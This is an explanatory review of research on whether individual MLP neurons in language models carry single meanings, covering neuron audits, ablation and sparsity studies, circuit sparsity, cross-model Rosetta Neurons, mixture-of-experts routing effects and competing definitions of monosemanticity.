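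But a chain of related steps can connect almost anything. The shine of eyes and headlights, for instance, could link cats to cars. If every such chain counted, recursive generalization would fit any neuron, including the one for cats and cars, and no evidence could refute it. One safeguard would be a blind test in which judges tried to distinguish the growth histories of real neurons from sequences assembled from several neurons' histories. Watching neurons during training already helps, because superposition does not predict that "diy" would appear before "do it yourself".

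### The 90 percent estimate

Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that about 90 percent of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and about 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. In 2023, the OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The two estimates come from different models, tools and criteria, so the increase can't be attributed to any one of these.

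Cammarata notes that the share of neurons with one meaning depends on the layer, on what counts as one meaning, and above all on how many weak activations are examined. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and one for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him. Each neuron would seem to cover several related topics if these weak activations were included, but only one if the audit were limited to strong activations.

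The audit tool also reported unrelated functions for the *Titanic* neuron. In many cases, the neuron was detecting that "boat" was about to come next. The tool missed this because it analyzed only the preceding text. Explaining a neuron by the next token is sensible, since a language model's task is to predict it, but this also gives auditors more categories to choose from, which makes it easier to find one that fits.

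The percentage of poles with one function also can't be taken as the percentage of neurons with one function. If 90 percent of poles have one function and a neuron's two poles are independent, both poles have one function in only 81 percent of neurons, and even in those neurons the two functions may be unrelated.

Cammarata looked more closely at small samples, counting only strong activations, and found that about 97 percent of cases were not arbitrary mixtures. This is a weaker claim than saying that each neuron has one meaning, because a mixture of related things also counts. Cammarata treats these figures as a rough indication of what networks are like, and included them partly because early readers wanted a number. In late November, inneratom-ai announced a labelling study to test the 90 percent claim.

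### Strong activations and modes

Tigges and colleagues studied a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture of experts* in which each MLP block consists of many smaller blocks called experts. A *router* sends each token to a few of these, and one shared expert processes every token. In each layer, the researchers kept the activations of the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts. Setting the other 92.2 percent of activations to zero raised the loss by 2.9 percent.

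If the original loss were 2 nats per token, a 2.9 percent increase would be 0.058 nats, which makes the correct token about 6 percent less likely on average. The effect on some tokens could be much larger, since the average would be the same if 98 percent of tokens were unchanged and the other 2 percent became about 18 times less likely. This ablation therefore supports the claim that predictions depend *mainly* on strong activations, but it doesn't show that weak ones never matter.

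Tigges and colleagues traced which upstream neurons caused each strong activation and how it affected downstream neurons. They grouped the activations by these small circuits and called each group a *mode*. Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode with far more causal effect than the others. The rest had a few modes.

Whether a neuron appears to have one meaning can depend on whether its modes are weighted by their effect or by how often they occur. Suppose a neuron fires 100 times, with 60 firings in one mode that change the output by 0.1 each and 40 in another that change it by 0.001 each. The first mode accounts for over 99 percent of the total effect, so the neuron has essentially one role in the network. But someone reading the texts that activate it would find a second topic in 40 percent of them.

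Superposition might also produce a small number of modes. In the toy models of 2022, each polysemantic neuron typically represented a handful of features. A neuron that responds to cats and cars could have just two modes. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. They claim that a neuron's important firings have a few functions that a short description can capture.

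They tested descriptions written by AI agents in three ways:

- **Detection.** A judge model with the description was 95 percent accurate against random text.
- **Simulation.** The judge predicted the neuron's strong activations token by token. Using these predictions recovered 73 percent of the restorable damage from ablating the neuron.
- **Synthesis.** Using the description, a model wrote texts that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

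The detection result is the least informative, since even describing the earlier unit for chess openings as "hobbies" scored 95 percent against random text. Simulation is a harder test, because the judge has to predict how strong the activations are, and mistakes count in proportion to how much they raise the loss. Suppose ablating a neuron raises the loss by 0.010, of which at most 0.008 can be restored. Recovering 73 percent of that 0.008 would lower the loss by about 0.006. A 73 percent recovery is good evidence that the descriptions capture much of what the neurons contribute, at least when they are strongly active.

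### What neurons add to the residual stream

A neuron can respond to many kinds of input and still have the same effect on the model's output each time. Shone and Dunlap illustrate this with a "John" neuron, which promotes that name in texts about password cracking and about the Gospels. An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention "John", so someone who relied on it would miss what the two kinds of text have in common.

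Shone and Dunlap read a neuron's output with the *J-lens*, short for Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of the rates at which one set of numbers changes with another. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) explain in *Circuits Updates* that the J-lens averages Jacobians over many token positions to get one linear map per layer, which shows what concepts the model represents at that layer. Some positions contribute very noisy values that corrupt the average, and a newer version of the lens works mostly by discarding them.

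With this method, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled. A neuron does this when its output vector, which is fixed, points towards both concepts. The mixed unit from the earlier example would count, because it raises the scores of "lipstick" and "wild boar" together. The result suggests that such neurons seldom matter in practice.

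The figure counts cases, not neurons, so it doesn't mean that 99 percent of neurons have one meaning. The figure also depends on a lens that averages over contexts. If later layers use a neuron's output in one way for legal texts and in another for recipes, the average may show only the more common use.

Shone and Dunlap also answer two other objections to interpreting single neurons. The first is that representations change from layer to layer. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. The second is that facts are spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap confirm that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but they find that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. A fact about Texas could therefore depend on many neurons that can each be interpreted individually.

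In their second post, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, without training on labelled examples. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, though usually less well than trained classifiers. The neurons' output vectors steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. So neurons carry a lot of usable information, but a neuron chosen for a property is often not the best available detector of it.

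### Circuits made of neurons

If features were spread thinly over all neurons, a description of any behaviour would need a huge number of them. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested this with subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Given "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". They measured this preference, m, as the score of the right verb minus the score of the wrong one. A good circuit should preserve the preference when the rest of the model is ablated:

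faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with everything ablated) / (m normally − m with everything ablated)

Here "ablated" means set to its average. Suppose the preference is normally 4 and falls to 0 when everything is ablated. If the circuit alone gives 3.8, its faithfulness is 0.95. A second measure, called completeness, uses the same formula but ablates only the circuit. It should be near 0, because the model shouldn't be able to do the task without the circuit.

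A circuit of about 200 neurons was close to perfect on both measures. This was about as small as the best circuits made of sparse autoencoder latents. The comparison came out differently from earlier ones for two reasons:

- Earlier work had usually compared latents with the coordinates of an MLP block's output, which have no special status. Using the hidden neurons instead made circuits about 100 times smaller.
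- Arora and colleagues switched to a more accurate way of choosing the neurons. For each input, it replaces the model's nonlinear steps with linear approximations. A neuron's score is the change in its activation between two versions of a sentence, such as "The parents" and "The parent", multiplied by the rate at which the preference changes with that activation.

They evaluated the circuits on the original model, so the approximations affected only which neurons they picked.

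Sparse circuits alone don't show that each neuron has a single meaning. The sentences studied followed fixed templates covering a few grammatical patterns, and a neuron that handles plural subjects in those sentences might do something unrelated in a recipe. But some of the earlier preference for latents seems to have come from comparing them with the wrong units.

A second experiment tested meaning more directly. To answer a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons with high scores for one such question and manually selected 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They then multiplied the activations in each group by a constant. This changed the model's top answer for every group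 except "state", in ways that fit the groups' labels. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for instance, the model named the capital of another state.

One neuron in the "say a capital" group had a consistent effect across 50 questions of this kind, and changing its strength could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of them. This is evidence that the neuron has a stable role, though all 50 questions asked about capitals. The 23 neurons were selected from 257, so it is also unclear how readable the others are. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

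### Neurons that recur across models

Dravid and colleagues provide evidence for both sides. They looked for *Rosetta Neurons*, which have counterparts in independently trained models. Two neurons from different models match if, on the same inputs, each is the neuron in its model whose activations correlate most strongly with the other's. A neuron that responds to an arbitrary mixture of features should rarely have a counterpart, since another model would probably mix different features.

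In language models with about 40,000 to 2 million neurons, the number of Rosetta Neurons grew as

number = c × Nᵃ

where N is the number of neurons, c is a constant, and a is between about 0.5 and 0.7. Suppose a is 0.6. When a model becomes 50 times larger, it has about 10.5 times as many Rosetta Neurons, but their share of all neurons falls to about a fifth of what it was. Untrained networks had few matches and no such trend.

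Rosetta Neurons also became more selective as models grew. Dravid and colleagues measured selectivity in language models by how strongly a neuron's output vector favours a few tokens. Average selectivity rose with model size for Rosetta Neurons but stayed near zero for other neurons. In image models, the share of neurons that GPT-5.4 classified as responding to a single visual feature rose with scale for Rosetta Neurons and fell for the rest.

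Their theoretical model explains this as a competition for limited room. Feature number r, counting from the most important, has importance r^−β, with β greater than 1. The network divides a budget proportional to N among the features, and each feature's share sᵣ is the strength of its signal in its best neuron relative to the other features mixed in there. The network maximises the sum of importance × log(1 + sᵣ), so making a signal cleaner helps less the cleaner it already is. The best allocation is

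sᵣ = (r₀ / r)^β − 1 for features up to rank r₀, and 0 for all others

where r₀ grows in proportion to N^(1/β). Suppose β is 2 and r₀ is 100:

| Feature's rank | Signal relative to interference | After quadrupling N |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 99 | 399 |
| 50 | 3 | 15 |
| 90 | 0.23 | 3.9 |
| 150 | 0 | 0.78 |

With four times as many neurons, r₀ only doubles to 200. The number of features with a fairly clean neuron therefore grows more slowly than the number of neurons, while the neurons that were already fairly clean become cleaner.

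Most neurons aren't Rosetta Neurons, and those that aren't were less selective, but this doesn't necessarily contradict the claim that about 90 percent of poles have one meaning. A neuron can be unselective by the token measure and still have one meaning. For example, a neuron in a middle layer may mainly affect later neurons, so its output vector needn't favour particular tokens. A neuron can also lack a counterpart because the other model divides the same topic differently, with one neuron for cars where the first has three.

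The theoretical model doesn't settle the matter either, because it assumes that there are more features than neurons. Its agreement with the data shows that superposition could explain the trends, but doesn't rule out other explanations. Dravid and colleagues describe their measures of monosemanticity as proxies suited to comparing populations.

Architecture may explain part of the disagreement. The language models in the main selectivity test belong to the Pythia family, whose neurons aren't gated, while Qwen3 uses gated ones. Arora and colleagues suggest that gating may have let models hold more features without becoming less sparse. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that the neurons of the image classifier AlexNet are less interpretable than its principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) and account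 for the network less completely. AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1, so Cammarata could similarly accept this result but deny that it applies to current models. To test that reply, researchers would have to apply the same measures to old and new architectures of similar size.

### Neurons per token and the effect of routing

Tigges and colleagues reported sparsity figures for only one model. inneratom-ai repeated the ablation in 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters, asking how many neurons each must keep per token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9 percent. In each of the four families of dense models, which have no experts, larger models needed a smaller *share* of their neurons but a larger *number*:

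| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold.

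The 2.9 percent limit is somewhat stricter for large models because they usually have a lower loss, so 2.9 percent of it is a smaller amount. This probably explains some of the rise, but hardly a factor of 20.

These counts measure sparsity and do not show whether each neuron has one meaning, since a larger model could use 286,000 neurons on a token and have one clear meaning for each. But the counts weaken the practical case for explaining models neuron by neuron, because a full account of a single prediction could involve hundreds of thousands of neurons, even if each had a perfect description.

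inneratom-ai also recounted the model that Tigges and colleagues had used. Their 7.8 percent left out the shared expert, whose neurons all stayed active. Including it, the share kept is about 18 percent. Ranking all the active neurons together gives a better result, with 12 percent enough to stay within the 2.9 percent limit. The model is still sparse by this count, though less so than the headline figure suggests.

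In mixture-of-experts models, the router can make a neuron look more selective than it is. Suppose a neuron in one expert responds equally to names of months, which make up 0.1 percent of tokens, and to surnames, which make up 1 percent. If the expert received all tokens, about 9 percent of the neuron's firings would be on months. But if the router sends the expert 90 percent of the months and 1 percent of the surnames, 90 percent of the firings are on months. The neuron then looks like a month detector, although most of this selectivity comes from the router.

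inneratom-ai tested this in two mixture-of-experts models by replacing the router with k-means, a standard method for sorting data into similar groups. With tokens grouped this way, the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the selectivity in those models therefore came from the sorting of tokens. inneratom-ai hadn't yet run the check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is, so the effect may be smaller there. Cammarata reports that dense and mixture-of-experts models look about equally clean, but that comparison rests on the preliminary audits.

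The month neuron's role in the running model can fairly be described as detecting months, because it never processes the surnames that the router sends elsewhere. This description fits the neuron's role better than the neuron itself, and it could fail if unusual text changed the routing.

### Unusual text

*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) focuses on unusual text. Interpretability researchers often hope to explain and anticipate surprising behaviour, so a description of a neuron is most valuable where ordinary text gives no guidance. The essay proposes judging an explanation's usefulness by whether it predicts the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt does. It lists several kinds of text to try, including artificial patterns that the model must learn from the prompt, random words, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, system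 prompts, and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards.

None of this shows that neurons change meaning on such text, but there are reasons to expect that some do. Loss on a general corpus depends little on rare inputs, and the neurons of the older model BERT seemed to have different meanings on different corpora. Tigges and colleagues also describe a neuron for Colorado with a rare mode for tornadoes, which a small sample could miss. Their study includes texts that activate neurons more strongly than any corpus passage, but a judge who writes texts to fit a description is unlikely to find an unrelated mode.

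### Superposition in the residual stream but not in neurons

The case for neurons doesn't require superposition to be absent from language models altogether. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that a typical model near its full capacity compresses features in the residual stream, by storing them along almost orthogonal directions, but not in its MLP neurons. Linsefors gives four reasons:

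1. Superposition everywhere would cause too much noise from interference.
2. The residual stream has a much greater need for compression.
3. Correcting the resulting errors is probably not worth the cost.
4. VPD, a method from Goodfire for interpreting a model's parameters, finds fewer active parts in MLP blocks than there are neurons.

In GPT-2 Small, each of the 12 MLP blocks has 3,072 neurons, and every neuron has its own axis within its block. But all 36,864 neurons write to the same 768-dimensional residual stream. That is 48 neurons per dimension, before counting attention, so many of their output vectors must overlap.

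If a neuron responds to one feature and interference from other features is usually weak, its nonlinear function can suppress that interference before it reaches the next layer. A neuron that mixes several features would pass the mixture on, and later neurons would have to separate the features despite interference of their own.

This argument shows that superposition in MLP neurons would have significant drawbacks, not that it doesn't occur. *Toy Models of Superposition* found superposition in neurons that had to compute absolute values, so training can produce it despite them, at least sometimes. The fourth reason is more direct, but a count of parts depends on the method used to find them, and a method that missed rare parts would give too low a number.

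Linsefors's view would explain why both sides have good evidence. Researchers measured interference between vectors that write to and read from the residual stream, while the evidence for neurons comes from measurements of MLP activations. If she is right, sparse autoencoders might still be useful for the residual stream, even if neurons were the better units inside MLP blocks.

Each neuron could have one meaning even though language models know far more facts than they have neurons, because each fact could depend on a combination of neurons. For example, 1,000 neurons for places, professions and so on can form over 160 million groups of three. Shone and Dunlap's finding that facts depend on many neurons with related meanings is consistent with this. Such an arrangement counts as superposition if each fact is a feature in its own right, but not if each fact is only a combination of features.

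### Disputes about fact and disputes about definition

Some of the disagreement would persist even if everyone had the same data. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* identifies five criteria that researchers use for a monosemantic unit and argues that separating their roles dissolves much of the apparent disagreement. The "John" neuron and the invented unit for lipstick and wild boars show how the criteria come apart:

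| Criterion | "John" neuron | Lipstick-and-boar unit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It fires on a coherent set of inputs | Only if "the next word is *John*" counts as a category | No |
| It reliably detects one concept | Untested over all text | No, because half its firings may be on the other concept |
| A short description fits its behaviour | Yes, "adds *John*" | Yes, if a list of two counts |
| It has a single causal role | Yes, on the known examples | Arguably, because it always raises the same two scores |
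| Nobody can split it into smaller parts | Unknown | No, because its inputs come from two upstream units |

Cammarata's audits mostly concern the first criterion, relaxed to allow related offshoots. Tigges and colleagues give priority to a neuron's functions in the network and treat the similarity of the texts that activate it as secondary. Shone and Dunlap concentrate on what a neuron contributes. Showing that a neuron fires on dissimilar texts therefore doesn't refute either of the last two studies, but a neuron with one output and many kinds of input may still be useless to someone who needs a detector.

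*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* stresses that polysemanticity is an observation and superposition is only one possible explanation of it, so counting polysemantic neurons can't show whether a model uses superposition.

Other disagreements are about facts, and experiments could resolve them. If recursive generalization explains most mixtures, independently trained models of the same design should often develop related mixtures, or at least mixtures that judges can distinguish from random pairings. If superposition explains them, the pairings should be mostly arbitrary and should favour features that seldom occur together. Experiments could also measure the share of poles with one function, once researchers agree on a threshold, a set of texts and a way to judge relatedness. To test how much the 90 percent figure depends on lenient judging, researchers could show raters real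 neurons, random directions and deliberate mixtures of two neurons without telling them which is which.
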